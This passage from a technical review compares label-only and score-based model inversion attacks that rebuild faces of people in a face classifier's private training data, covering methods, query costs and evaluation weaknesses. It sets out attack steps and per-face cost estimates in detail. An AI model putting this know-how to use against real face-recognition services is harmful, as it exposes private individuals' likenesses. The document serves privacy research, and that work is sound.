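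Li, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger shortfall with a classifier covering 8,631 people. They generated faces with two ready-made generators, one trained on CelebA and one on FFHQ, and counted the people whose names the classifier never assigned to a face. The last column shows the expected result if every name were equally likely.

| Faces generated | No face, CelebA generator | No face, FFHQ generator | No face if all names were equally likely |
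|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 74.9% |
| 5,000 | 82.4% | 75.7% | 56.0% |
| 10,000 | 74.9% | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| 20,000 | 65.9% | 53.8% | 9.9% |

After 40,000 generated faces, more than half of the people still had none assigned to them. Most additional faces were assigned to people who already had several. A generator trained on more varied photographs helped somewhat, as the FFHQ column shows, but a more powerful generator trained on the same photographs made little difference.

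A first face is also useless if images deeper inside the label's region don't look like the person. The *Trap-MID* defence trains a classifier to respond to nearly invisible patterns as if they were people's faces. Against this defence, 820,000 rounds of sampling produced first faces for only 942 of the 1,000 people. In the easier test with any 300 people, BREP-MI found its first faces after 171 rounds, but the evaluation classifier recognised none of the final faces.

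People on the same classifier's list therefore face very different risks from a label-only attack. For each generator, Li, Zhang and colleagues listed the 300 people whose names came up most often. After 40,000 faces, 63 people were on both lists, while two random lists of that length would share about ten. Some people are easier to find whichever of the two sets of public photographs the attacker uses. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier's list is too long for an attacker to target everyone on it using labels alone. They propose that a label-only attacker try to expose as many people as possible with few queries, starting with the names that come up most often.

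## Rebuilding the missing scores with a substitute model

BREP-MI uses the labels of altered faces only to choose its next step, but an attacker can also count how many altered copies of a face keep its label. If 95 of 100 slightly altered copies of one face keep the label A, and only 60 of 100 copies of another face do, the classifier is probably more confident about the first face. Counting turns yes-or-no labels into a graded number that can stand in for the hidden confidence score.

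### A score from repeated labels

For a flat decision boundary, the relationship is exact. Suppose an image lies at a distance $d$ from the boundary, and the attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The share of copies that lose the label is therefore

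$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$. If 16% of the copies lose the label, the boundary is one $\sigma$ away. If 2.3% do, it is two $\sigma$ away.

Estimating the distance precisely takes many queries. With 100 copies, a true share of 6.7% typically comes out between about 4% and 9%, which puts the distance between 1.3$\sigma$ and 1.7$\sigma$. Ten thousand copies narrow this to between 1.48$\sigma$ and 1.52$\sigma$. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many queries, whereas a classifier that returns scores gives several decimal places at once.

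The method also needs an image that the attacker can submit. If only the label of a hidden photograph leaks, the attacker has nothing to alter and can't estimate that photograph's scores. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* likewise assumes, in its tests of image reconstruction, that the attacker has output vectors or internal features, which label-only access doesn't provide. Repeated labels can therefore help with class reconstruction but not with image reconstruction.

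### From error rates to score vectors

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, used this relationship to make up the score vectors that an inversion model needs. For person A, their attack works as follows:

1. Collect photographs of A, add noise to each, submit them and record the share $\mu$ that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Convert $\mu$ into a distance $d$ with the formula above.
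3. Train a simple linear model to tell A's photographs from other people's. It gives each pixel a weight and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Use this model to convert the distance into a score, $h = 1/(1+e^{-d\lVert w \rVert})$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of its list of weights.
5. Divide the remainder, $1-h$, equally among all the other people.
6. Repeat with different subsets of A's photographs. Pair each resulting vector with a random photograph from its subset, and train the inversion model on the pairs.

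Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 6.7% of the noisy photographs get a different label, and the linear model's weight vector has length 2. The distance is then 0.75 and the score is 0.82. With ten classes, each of the other nine classes gets a score of 0.02.

Step 4 assumes that the target model's confidence grows with distance in the same way as the linear model's. The length of the weights depends on the attacker's data and training, so the resulting score is only loosely related to the real one. Step 5 does not account for whom A resembles. Ye and colleagues also tried to estimate the other scores from pixel differences between photographs of different classes, but this hardly improved the reconstructions.

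They compared the attack with three others that feed an inversion model different inputs. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Input to the inversion model | FaceScrub | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| All of the classifier's real scores | 0.179 | 0.841 |
| The real top score, with zeros elsewhere | 0.219 | 0.872 |
| A top score estimated from labels | 0.221 | 0.873 |
| 1 for the label, with zeros elsewhere | 0.297 | 0.968 |

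The estimated score did almost as well as the real top score, but that is an easy standard to meet, because the top score alone reveals little about a photograph beyond its class. For the two inputs made from labels, Ye and colleagues measured the error against randomly chosen photographs of the class, since these attacks don't try to reconstruct a particular one. Both inputs depend only on the class, so the gap between them probably comes from how the inversion models trained rather than from extra information about the image.

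The larger problem is that the likeness may have come from the attacker's own photographs. Unlike the usual auxiliary data, these show the target people themselves, with about 20 photographs of each person in FaceScrub, though mostly in profile. When Ye and colleagues replaced them with CelebA photographs of other people, the attack produced "average" faces that looked alike for every target. An inversion model given the full scores still recovered the input photographs reasonably well.

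The results suggest that error rates are not very informative about people the classifier has no class for. They also imply that much of the likeness came from the attacker's own photographs. The attack shows how to estimate a score from labels, but it is weak evidence that labels alone reveal a face.

### Training a generator with the target's labels

LOKT, the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, needs no photographs of the people in the private data. It collects one label for each of millions of generated faces, rather than many labels for one image, and trains a surrogate model to predict those labels. Any white-box attack can then run on the surrogate.

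A surrogate trained on public photographs labeled by the target model learns little about people whose names the target rarely assigns. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train a generator that can produce faces for a requested name.

They adapted a design called ACGAN, a GAN whose discriminator has an additional output, the classifier head, that names the class of an image. Their version, T-ACGAN, brings in the target model during training:

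1. The generator $G$ receives a random latent vector $z$ and a requested name $y$, and makes a face $x_f = G(z, y)$.
2. The attacker submits the face to the target model $T$, which returns the label $\tilde{y} = T(x_f)$.
3. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated faces from public photographs $x_p$, and the classifier head learns to answer $\tilde{y}$ for the generated face.
4. The generator learns to make faces that pass as real and that the classifier head recognises as the requested person $y$.

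The discriminator and classifier head minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{D,C} = -\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_f)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real} \mid x_p)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(c = \tilde{y} \mid x_f)]$$

and the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{G} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_f)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(c = y \mid x_f)]$$

Here $c$ is the classifier head's output. An ordinary ACGAN has $y$ in both formulas. Suppose the generator is given the label A but produces a face that the target model labels C. An ordinary ACGAN would train its classifier head to label this face A, while T-ACGAN trains it to output C, as the target does. The generator is still penalized for not producing A. Because the target's label provides no gradient, the generator learns through the classifier head instead.

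In the first 5,000 training iterations, the requested name and the returned label almost never matched, so nearly every requested name would have been a wrong training label. Agreement then rose gradually over 100,000 iterations, but it stayed lower when the public photographs came from FFHQ instead of CelebA.

The classifier head already works as a surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues also used the finished generator to make 500 faces for each name, had the target model label them, and trained separate surrogates on the labeled faces. These surrogates were DenseNets, a standard type of image classifier, used alone or as a group of three.

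LOKT gets more information from each label than BREP-MI does because it learns from whichever name the target model returns, and the same surrogate can then be used to attack everyone. But if the target model never returns a person's name, the classifier head has no example of that person and can do little to guide the generator toward them. Nguyen and colleagues tested classifiers covering at most 1,000 people, far fewer than the one for which Li and colleagues found that most names were never returned.

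### Why a surrogate trained on labels ranks faces

The surrogate is trained without any scores from the target model, yet the attack uses the surrogate's scores to choose between faces. This works partly because training averages the labels of similar images. Suppose the target labels 70 of 100 very similar faces A and the rest B. If the surrogate can't distinguish these faces, it minimises its loss by giving each one a score of 0.70 for A. This is much like counting the labels the target gives to altered copies of an image, except that it uses different generated faces instead of copies.

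However, a large network can tell the faces apart and could eventually memorise every label with a score near 1. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the ranking may still hold, citing a 2017 finding by Arpit and colleagues that deep networks learn simple, general patterns first and fit the exceptions later. Many of the faces labelled A share recognisable features, while others look quite different. The surrogate should fit the typical faces early and score them highly. The target model also tends to score typical faces highly, so the same faces should rank near the top in both models.

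To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used an outside face-recognition model to convert generated faces into lists of features. For each person, they called the 70% of faces nearest the average "easy" and the other 30% "hard". The easy faces tended to score higher on the target model. For a dozen people, they also tracked the scores while a surrogate trained. The easy faces' scores rose faster, and many were high by epoch 200, while few of the hard faces' scores were.

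The researchers also took generated faces that the surrogate scored above 0.9 and looked up the target model's scores for them, which a real attacker couldn't do. Most of these scores were high and few were low. This was also true in a set of 500,000 faces that the surrogate had not trained on. But if 70% of generated faces are easy and these usually score highly on the target, some of this agreement would occur even with a surrogate that ranked faces poorly. The paper shows the result as histograms and doesn't report how closely the two models' rankings match overall.

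A more direct test is to run the same white-box attack on the target model and on its surrogates. Nguyen and colleagues did this for the CelebA classifier FaceNet64, using KED-MI and PLG-MI, whose generator takes the person's name as input.

| Model under attack | KED-MI accuracy | PLG-MI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 81.1% | 99.0% |
| Classifier head of T-ACGAN | 42.1% | 81.0% |
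| One DenseNet-161 | 65.1% | 92.8% |
| Three DenseNets | 69.0% | 93.9% |

PLG-MI did about 5 percentage points worse, and KED-MI about 12, when they attacked three DenseNet surrogates instead of the target. The surrogates can guide an attack, but how well depends on the attack. PLG-MI may have lost less partly because, when it attacks a surrogate, it searches T-ACGAN's generator, which has already learned from the target's labels to generate images of a specified person.

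### How much the new generator contributes

Nguyen and colleagues compared five ways of training a surrogate, using the same network design and then running KED-MI each time. The target was again FaceNet64, and both the private and public data came from CelebA.

| How the surrogate trained | Attack accuracy | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|
| Public photographs labelled by the target | 5.87% | 1,936 |
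| The same, with extra copies to even out the classes | 9.60% | 1,890 |
| Ordinary ACGAN on the labelled photographs | 6.47% | 1,771 |
| Ordinary ACGAN on the evened-out photographs | 7.87% | 1,785 |
| T-ACGAN | 42.07% | 1,474 |

Balancing the classes helped only slightly, presumably because altered copies of a few photographs add little variety. The large improvement came only when the target model labelled faces generated during training. An ordinary ACGAN also generates new faces, but the target never labels them.

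The comparison doesn't separate the effect of T-ACGAN's design from the effect of the number of labels. The public set contains 30,000 photographs, or 30 per private person on average, while T-ACGAN's training used about 12 million labels. A fairer comparison would give the simpler methods millions of labelled faces too.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained surrogates with DFMS-HL, a general method for copying a classifier from its labels, and attacked them with PLG-MI. Attack accuracy was 14.0% when the surrogate was a discriminator with a classifier head and 67.1% when it was a DenseNet-161. LOKT's surrogates, which are trained with T-ACGAN, gave 81.0% and 92.8% for the same two designs. A general-purpose copy can thus support a fairly successful attack, but T-ACGAN's surrogates work better.

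### LOKT and BREP-MI on the same classifiers

In the main tests, Nguyen and colleagues attacked the surrogates with PLG-MI and ran BREP-MI directly on the target models. They took the evaluation classifiers and the division of people into private and public groups from the BREP-MI study.

| Private data | Target model | Public data | BREP-MI | LOKT, classifier head | LOKT, three DenseNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
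| CelebA | FaceNet64 | CelebA | 73.93% | 81.00% | 93.93% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | CelebA | 71.47% | 72.07% | 92.13% |
| CelebA | VGG16 | CelebA | 57.40% | 71.33% | 87.27% |
| CelebA | FaceNet64 | FFHQ | 43.00% | 43.27% | 62.07% |
| PubFig83 | FaceNet64 | PubFig83 | 55.60% | 74.80% | 80.00% |
| PubFig83 | FaceNet64 | FFHQ | 72.80% | 85.60% | 94.40% |
| FaceScrub | FaceNet64 | FaceScrub | 40.20% | 45.70% | 58.60% |
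| FaceScrub | FaceNet64 | FFHQ | 37.30% | 44.50% | 53.70% |

With three DenseNets, LOKT was 16 to 30 percentage points more accurate than BREP-MI in every row. On CelebA with matching public data, it also did better than RLB-MI did on similar classifiers, even though RLB-MI uses confidence scores.

The classifier head alone did not always outperform BREP-MI. On the ResNet-152, the two attacks were nearly equal in accuracy, but the classifier head produced faces further from the private photographs, with a KNN distance of 1,359 against 1,277. Most of the improvement over BREP-MI on that model came from training separate surrogates on another 500,000 labelled faces.

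LOKT's usual generator has a different design from BREP-MI's, which could have given LOKT an advantage. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained another T-ACGAN with BREP-MI's generator design. On FaceNet64, accuracy hardly changed with CelebA as public data (93.20%) and rose from 62.07% to 72.33% with FFHQ, so a better generator design doesn't explain LOKT's lead.

At 128 by 128 pixels, LOKT and BREP-MI each lost between 21 and 22 percentage points of accuracy. LOKT reached 70.60% on the ResNet-152, still about 20 points ahead of BREP-MI.

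An attack that follows a surrogate's gradients could also produce faces that fool the evaluation classifier without looking like the person. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk five real photographs of a person and asked them to pick the better of two reconstructions. The test covered 50 people from CelebA, with ten workers for each. In 64.3% of comparisons, the workers preferred LOKT's face to BREP-MI's. This supports the ranking of the two attacks, but the workers had to choose one of the faces, so it doesn't show how many faces they would have recognised.

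### Generating a face directly from its label

*Unstoppable Attack* uses a generator without a surrogate model or a search. The attacker labels public photographs with the target model and uses them to train this generator, a conditional diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. The generator uses the label to determine what kind of face to produce. In the paper's example, a classifier with no classes for 7 or 9 labels images of those digits as 1, and the generator learns from them what a 1 looks like.

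During training, the generator sees no label 10% of the time, so it learns to remove noise both with and without one. To reconstruct person $l$, it combines its two estimates of the noise in the current image $x_t$ at step $t$:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+\omega)\,\varepsilon(x_t, t, l) - \omega\,\varepsilon(x_t, t)$$

The guidance strength $\omega$ sets how much the generator exaggerates the label's effect. At the paper's setting of 4, the generator takes five times the estimate with the label and subtracts four times the estimate without it. A higher setting brings out more of the person's features but makes the picture less realistic. The attack then adjusts the brightness because the raw images look wrong, which the paper attributes to training on photographs of many different people under one label.

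The generator can make many faces for one person, and the attacker chooses among them by counting labels. The attack randomly crops and flips each face $M$ times, submits every version and computes

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[T(t_i(x)) = l\big]$$

where $t_i$ is a random crop or flip and the bracket counts as 1 if the label is still $l$ and 0 if not. The faces with the highest shares are the final output. This share does the same job as the average score that CG-MI uses to choose its final images.

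The generated faces looked better for people whom the target model recognised more often, and they kept the label in a larger share of their altered versions. For one person whom the model never identified correctly in testing, the best generated face kept the label in only 38% of the altered versions. The paper suggests that a more accurate classifier assigns more, and more similar, public photographs to a person, which gives the generator more to learn from.

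The main experiment used a FaceScrub classifier covering 530 people and about 196,000 CelebA photographs of other people. Training the generator took only one label per photograph. The paper reports more accurate and more similar faces than earlier generators produced. It compared only the generators, with no search afterwards, so the result doesn't show that the attack beats BREP-MI's complete search or LOKT.

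### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 work on attacks without auxiliary photographs, Ye and colleagues again use noise to find the decision boundary, but no longer convert it into a score. The attacker starts from an AI-generated picture of a class, adds increasing amounts of noise, and submits several copies to the target model at each level. The attacker stops as soon as the model gives one copy a different label, and keeps the copies from earlier levels as training data. Adding them makes the training data more varied than the clean, typical pictures that image generators tend to produce, which helps to train a substitute for the target model. However, Ye and colleagues' label-only inversion attack still only selects a generated picture.

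In 2026, *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* tested BREP-MI and LOKT on faces and other body features. It counts a reconstruction as a success only if both the target model and a separate evaluation classifier identify it as the intended person. By this stricter measure, BREP-MI succeeded for 52% of people on a face classifier, 66% on an iris classifier and 20% on a palmprint classifier. The paper suggests that palmprints are harder because a generator trained on other people's palms may not produce the fine lines that identify a particular hand. But LOKT did about equally well on palmprints and faces, so BREP-MI's low palmprint figure reflects its search at least as much as any lack of information in the labels.

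## How large the measured gap between scores and labels is

An attacker who sees confidence scores can discard them at no cost in queries. Let $S(q)$ be the attack accuracy of the best possible attack that uses scores and makes $q$ queries, and let $L(q)$ be the same for labels. With the same target model, auxiliary data and evaluation classifier,

$$S(q) \geq L(q)$$

The difference $S(q) - L(q)$ is how much the scores help the attacker. No one can measure it directly, because no one knows the best possible attack of either kind. A published attack gives only a lower bound. A label-only attack that reaches 70% shows that both $S$ and $L$ are at least 70%, while a score-based attack that reaches 70% shows this only for $S$. Subtracting one published accuracy from another can therefore overstate the difference, understate it or give it the wrong sign.

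### When the label-only attack does better

Kahla and colleagues compared BREP-MI, which uses only labels, with Yang and colleagues' inversion model, which trains on full score vectors. BREP-MI's attack accuracy was 75.67% on CelebA, 66% on PubFig83 and 35.68% on FaceScrub, compared with 1.67%, 2% and 0.5% for the inversion model. They note that an attack with scores should "theoretically" be an upper bound on the accuracy of theirs.

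The inversion model had no GAN generator to keep its faces realistic, which is the explanation Kahla and colleagues favour for its poor result. It was also handicapped by having to work from an invented score vector for each person instead of a real one. The same method reached 11.1% when Han and colleagues ran it on the same type of CelebA classifier, so the result also depends on the details of the set-up.

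In the same test on PubFig83, BREP-MI also beat KED-MI, a white-box attack, by 66% to 62%. An attacker with white-box access can compute every label, so this result can't mean that labels are more informative than the model's parameters.

MIRROR is a fairer comparison because it uses the target model's scores throughout its search. Han and colleagues gave it the same generator as BREP-MI, which uses only labels, and MIRROR still did worse on CelebA (53.0% against 72.1%) and PubFig83 (28% against 40%). The two tied at 32.5% on FaceScrub, where MIRROR's faces were closer to the private photographs. The shared generator may have hurt MIRROR's results, since MIRROR was designed around StyleGAN's style vectors.

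### RLB-MI and BREP-MI with the same generator

Han and colleagues' comparison of RLB-MI with BREP-MI is more informative because its score-based attack, RLB-MI, is strong. Both attacks used the same generator, target models and evaluation classifiers. The target is the Face.evoLVe network unless the table lists another.

| Private data | Public data | RLB-MI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) | Difference in points |
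|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 79.3% | 72.1% | 7.2 |
| CelebA (ResNet-152) | CelebA | 80.4% | 72.9% | 7.5 |
| CelebA (VGG16) | CelebA | 65.9% | 58.1% | 7.8 |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 47.5% | 32.5% | 15.0 |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 42.0% | 40.0% | 2.0 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.3% | 41.0% | 2.3 |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 38.5% | 26.0% | 12.5 |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 40.0% | 36.0% | 4.0 |

RLB-MI was ahead in every row, but some of the differences are too small to be strong evidence. PubFig83 has only 50 private people, so its differences amount to one face and two faces. With PubFig83's own public photographs, BREP-MI's faces were slightly closer to the private photographs than RLB-MI's, with a KNN distance of 2,074 against 2,113. The difference of 2.3 points on CelebA with FFHQ could also be chance, even if the test covered all 1,000 people. The differences of about 7 points on CelebA and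 12 to 15 points on FaceScrub are harder to attribute to chance.

These differences still depend on how well each attack searches. RLB-MI leads by 7 points in the first row with SAC as its learning algorithm, but it would have trailed by 4 with TD3 and by 34 with DDPG. If Han and colleagues had used TD3, their paper would have shown a label-only attack beating every attack that uses scores.

### Why figures from different papers don't mix

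Three papers report results for BREP-MI on the same network design, called FaceNet64 in two of them. These results often differ from paper to paper by more than RLB-MI and BREP-MI differ in the table above.

| Private data | Public data | Kahla and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 75.7% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 35.7% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
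| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 66.0% | 40.0% | 55.6% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 46.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 39.2% | 26.0% | 37.3% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 80.0% | 36.0% | 72.8% |

On PubFig83 with FFHQ, the highest figure is more than twice the lowest. When Han and colleagues tested both attacks, RLB-MI, which uses scores, did slightly better than BREP-MI, which uses only labels. But comparing their 40% for RLB-MI with Kahla and colleagues' 80% for BREP-MI would make labels appear twice as useful as scores.

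Han and colleagues trained their own evaluation classifiers, which probably explains part of the spread. But Nguyen and colleagues used the target models and evaluation classifiers that Kahla and colleagues had released, and their PubFig83 result was still 10 points lower, although with so few people that difference is only five faces.

Shou's paper on PPO-MI appears to take three numbers from Kahla and colleagues' table and put the last one under the wrong name. For PubFig83 with FFHQ, it lists 28% for GMI, 88% for KED-MI and 4% for MIRROR. Kahla and colleagues report the same numbers, but their 4% is for the inversion model, and they didn't test MIRROR. Han and colleagues measured MIRROR at 26% in that setting.

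### How much room LOKT leaves for scores

LOKT, which attacks surrogate models trained on the target's labels, is much more accurate than BREP-MI. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with BREP-MI and three white-box attacks, but not with any score-based attack. However, LOKT reached 93.9% accuracy on the FaceNet64 classifier for CelebA, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so with LOKT's number of queries, the best score-based attack can't beat the best label-only attack by more than about 6 points in this test.

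The limit is looser on other data. PLG-MI, the strongest white-box attack in the comparison, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could still improve.

| Private data | Target model | Public data | LOKT (labels) | PLG-MI (white-box) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | FaceNet64 | CelebA | 93.9% | 99.0% | 5.1 |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | CelebA | 92.1% | 100.0% | 7.9 |
| CelebA | VGG16 | CelebA | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 |
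| CelebA | FaceNet64 | FFHQ | 62.1% | 95.0% | 32.9 |
| FaceScrub | FaceNet64 | FaceScrub | 58.6% | 92.5% | 33.9 |
| FaceScrub | FaceNet64 | FFHQ | 53.7% | 89.1% | 35.4 |
| PubFig83 | FaceNet64 | PubFig83 | 80.0% | 99.6% | 19.6 |
| PubFig83 | FaceNet64 | FFHQ | 94.4% | 100.0% | 5.6 |

An attacker with scores has more information than LOKT and less than PLG-MI, so scores might account for some of each difference between the two. How much is unknown, because PLG-MI also uses the target model's gradients. The differences are largest on FaceScrub, where RLB-MI also had its largest lead over BREP-MI. CelebA with FFHQ is an exception to this pattern, since PLG-MI leads LOKT by 33 points there but RLB-MI led BREP-MI by only 2. Either RLB-MI uses the scores poorly in that setting or the gradients matter more there.

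A direct test would be to train LOKT's surrogates twice on the same generated faces, once with the target's labels and once with its full score vectors. Everything else would stay the same, including the attack on the surrogate.

### How many queries each attack makes

Papers disagree about how many queries RLB-MI and BREP-MI need, mostly because they count different things.

Li, Zhang and colleagues count 80,000 queries per person for RLB-MI, while Shou lists 40,000. The attack trains for 40,000 one-step episodes and scores two images in each. In Han and colleagues' main experiments the two images are identical, so an attacker who notices this needs only 40,000 queries.

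Kahla and colleagues report that BREP-MI takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. Nguyen and colleagues counted 17.98 million queries for 300 people on the same type of classifier, or about 60,000 per person.

The lower figure matches the point after which BREP-MI gains almost no more faces. In Kahla and colleagues' CelebA test, the attack took an average of 336 iterations to reach a radius of 7.43 and 503 to reach 9.65. At 32 queries per iteration, that is about 10,800 and 16,100 queries.

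However, BREP-MI stops only after 1,000 unsuccessful iterations at one radius. These iterations alone take about 33,000 queries, including the one that checks each new position. Judging by how many people reached each radius, the last success came after roughly 700 iterations on average. A complete run then takes about 1,700 iterations, or 56,000 queries. The search for first faces brings the total close to Nguyen and colleagues' 60,000.

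LOKT used 12.66 million queries in total: 12.16 million to train its generator and 500,000 to label faces for the separate surrogates. After that, it can attack everyone on the classifier's list without further queries. The table uses 40,000 queries for RLB-MI and 60,000 for BREP-MI. It also includes Li, Zhang and colleagues' figures for MIRROR and for their own attack, SMILE.

| Attack | Output | Queries made once | Queries per person | Total for 1 person | Total for 300 people |
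|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | Scores | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 302,500 |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 12 million |
| MIRROR | Scores | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 6.1 million |
| BREP-MI | Labels | (included per person) | 60,000 | 60,000 | 18 million |
| LOKT | Labels | 12.66 million | 0 | 12.66 million | 12.66 million |

LOKT needs fewer queries than full runs of BREP-MI only if the attacker wants to reconstruct the faces of at least 212 people. For one person, it needs about 200 times as many. Li, Zhang and colleagues put the price of a commercial face-recognition query at $0.001 or more. At that price, reconstructing one face would cost at least $3.50 with SMILE, $40 with RLB-MI, $60 with BREP-MI and $12,660 with LOKT. Li, Zhang and colleagues also point out that an attack on one person is easy to detect because it sends many similar faces to the service.

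RLB-MI's lead over BREP-MI doesn't seem to come from making more queries, provided Han and colleagues ran BREP-MI to its usual stopping point.

SMILE suggests that scores may reduce the number of queries more than they improve accuracy. Even if stopped early, BREP-MI would need three to five times as many queries as SMILE for one person. The scores alone don't account for this difference, because the two figures come from different classifiers and SMILE also starts from a face-recognition network that someone else has already trained.

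### One attack in two versions

Few studies keep the method fixed and change only the output. Ye and colleagues (2022) did this with an inversion model, but they measured the error differently for scores and for labels. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) designed a score version and a label version of one attack on survey and census records. Both versions infer one missing answer in a person's record, as Fredrikson and colleagues' attacks did.

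One of their tests uses the same marriage survey and the same question about pornographic films. The attacker already knows how happy the person said the marriage was. The attacker submits the record twice, once with "yes" and once with "no", and compares the predictions with the person's real answer about the marriage. The score version then follows three rules:

- If only one of the two gives the correct prediction, choose that one.
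- If both do, choose the one with the higher confidence score.
- If neither does, choose the one with the lower confidence score.

Without scores, the attacker can apply only the first rule. The attacker collects the records whose missing answer this rule determines and uses them to train a separate attack model, which predicts the missing answer from the rest of the record. The attacker then applies this model to every record.

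The first rule gives an answer for only a minority of records, and that answer is often wrong. The table shows this for two of the datasets. The second is the Adult census data, where the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the attacker wants to know whether the person is married.

| Data and target model | Training records | Settled by the first rule | Correct among these |
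|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey, decision tree | 15,235 | 2,387 (16%) | 65% |
| Social survey, neural network | 15,235 | 1,011 (7%) | 56% |
| Adult, decision tree | 35,222 | 9,263 (26%) | 78% |
| Adult, neural network | 35,222 | 9,960 (28%) | 75% |

For 84% of the survey records attacked through the decision tree, the score version had to rely on confidence scores, while the label version relied on patterns from the other 16%. Mehnaz and colleagues still found that the two versions performed about equally well with the same number of queries.

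The label version had an advantage, though, because its attacker knows the correct class of every training record, while the score version needs this only for the records under attack. An attacker with scores could also train the separate attack model, so the result shows only that using scores through these rules gained little, not that scores are worthless. The tie on the survey's neural network is even less informative, because neither version did much better than random guessing.

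The result also does not carry over to faces. The attacker in this attack knows almost the entire record and chooses between two possible answers, whereas an attacker who reconstructs a face has no list of candidates to choose from.

### What attack accuracy counts

The comparisons between RLB-MI, BREP-MI and LOKT all depend on an evaluation classifier. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue that this classifier accepts many faces that don't look like the intended person. Two of LOKT's developers, Nguyen and Cheung, also worked on this paper.

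For a face $\hat{x}$ that is supposed to show person $y$, the problem arises when

$$T(\hat{x}) = y, \qquad E(\hat{x}) = y, \qquad O(\hat{x}) \neq y$$

where $T$ is the target model, $E$ is the evaluation classifier and $O$ is an ideal judge. Such a face is a Type I adversarial example, an image that differs clearly from the real thing but keeps its label. The more familiar Type II examples are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Because researchers train $E$ on the same photographs and for the same task as $T$, an image that fools one is likely to fool the other.

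Ho and colleagues used a large language model with image input to judge reconstructions. They then checked how often an evaluation classifier accepted the reconstructions that the language model rejected. For comparison, they took the same number of real FFHQ photographs of other people and assigned each a random name from the target model's list.

| Attack and private data | Evaluation classifier | Accepted rejected reconstructions | Accepted real photographs with random names |
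|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

Both attacks are white-box. Ho and colleagues conclude that many of the accepted faces contain adversarial features. The rejected reconstructions do fool the evaluation classifiers, but the comparison with real photographs exaggerates the contrast. The attack selected faces that the target model assigned to the person, while the real photographs were given names at random. With 530 names, a random guess would match about 0.2% of the time. A fairer control would use real photographs of strangers that the target model misclassifies as the person, since another classifier might often make the same mistake.

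The percentages also don't measure what share of an attack's reported successes is false. Suppose an attack produces 100 faces and the evaluation classifier accepts all of them, including those the judge rejects, so its reported accuracy is 100%. The true accuracy is 90% if the judge rejects 10 faces and 20% if it rejects 80.

The problem affects LOKT directly, because LOKT runs PLG-MI on its surrogates and Nguyen and colleagues used an evaluation classifier of the same type as the one in the last row. People in their user study preferred LOKT's faces to BREP-MI's, but this doesn't confirm the size of LOKT's lead.

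Distorted faces that fool the evaluation classifier could also skew the comparison between scores and labels. If RLB-MI succeeds with such faces more often than BREP-MI does, part of its lead comes from fooling the classifier. RLB-MI has better KNN distances in seven of Han and colleagues' eight comparisons, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the distances are computed from the same classifier's features. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* recommends combining several measures because no single one is enough to establish inversion.

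### Whether a recognised face reveals training images

A face that any judge would accept may not resemble a particular training photograph. Mehnaz and colleagues point out that any classifier that has learned what distinguishes a class will probably remain vulnerable to class reconstruction.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports an experiment that deleted all but the same 1,100 or so of the 50,176 pixel positions from every 224-by-224 training image. A ResNet-152 trained on the remaining pixels still identified 91.0% of the test faces. IF-GMI, a recent white-box attack, reached an attack accuracy of 86.0% against this model, compared with 88.6% against an ordinary ResNet-152 of similar test accuracy.

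The classifier never received the deleted pixels, so the attack can't have recovered them from it. The generator must have filled them in from what faces usually look like. An attack can therefore reach 86% accuracy even when it can't recover most of each training image.

The same paper includes the opposite case, a ResNet-152 that memorised its training images with randomly shuffled names. It gave 99.6% of the training images their shuffled names but identified only 0.1% of new images correctly. The attack's faces were at a distance of 1.249 from the training photographs in a face-recognition network's feature space, compared with 0.768 for a normally trained classifier. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each shuffled name covered photographs of many different people, so there was no single face for the attack to find.

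The differences between RLB-MI and BREP-MI therefore concern only how well an attacker can find a person's likeness, not how much scores help to recover a specific photograph.

### Larger images and longer lists

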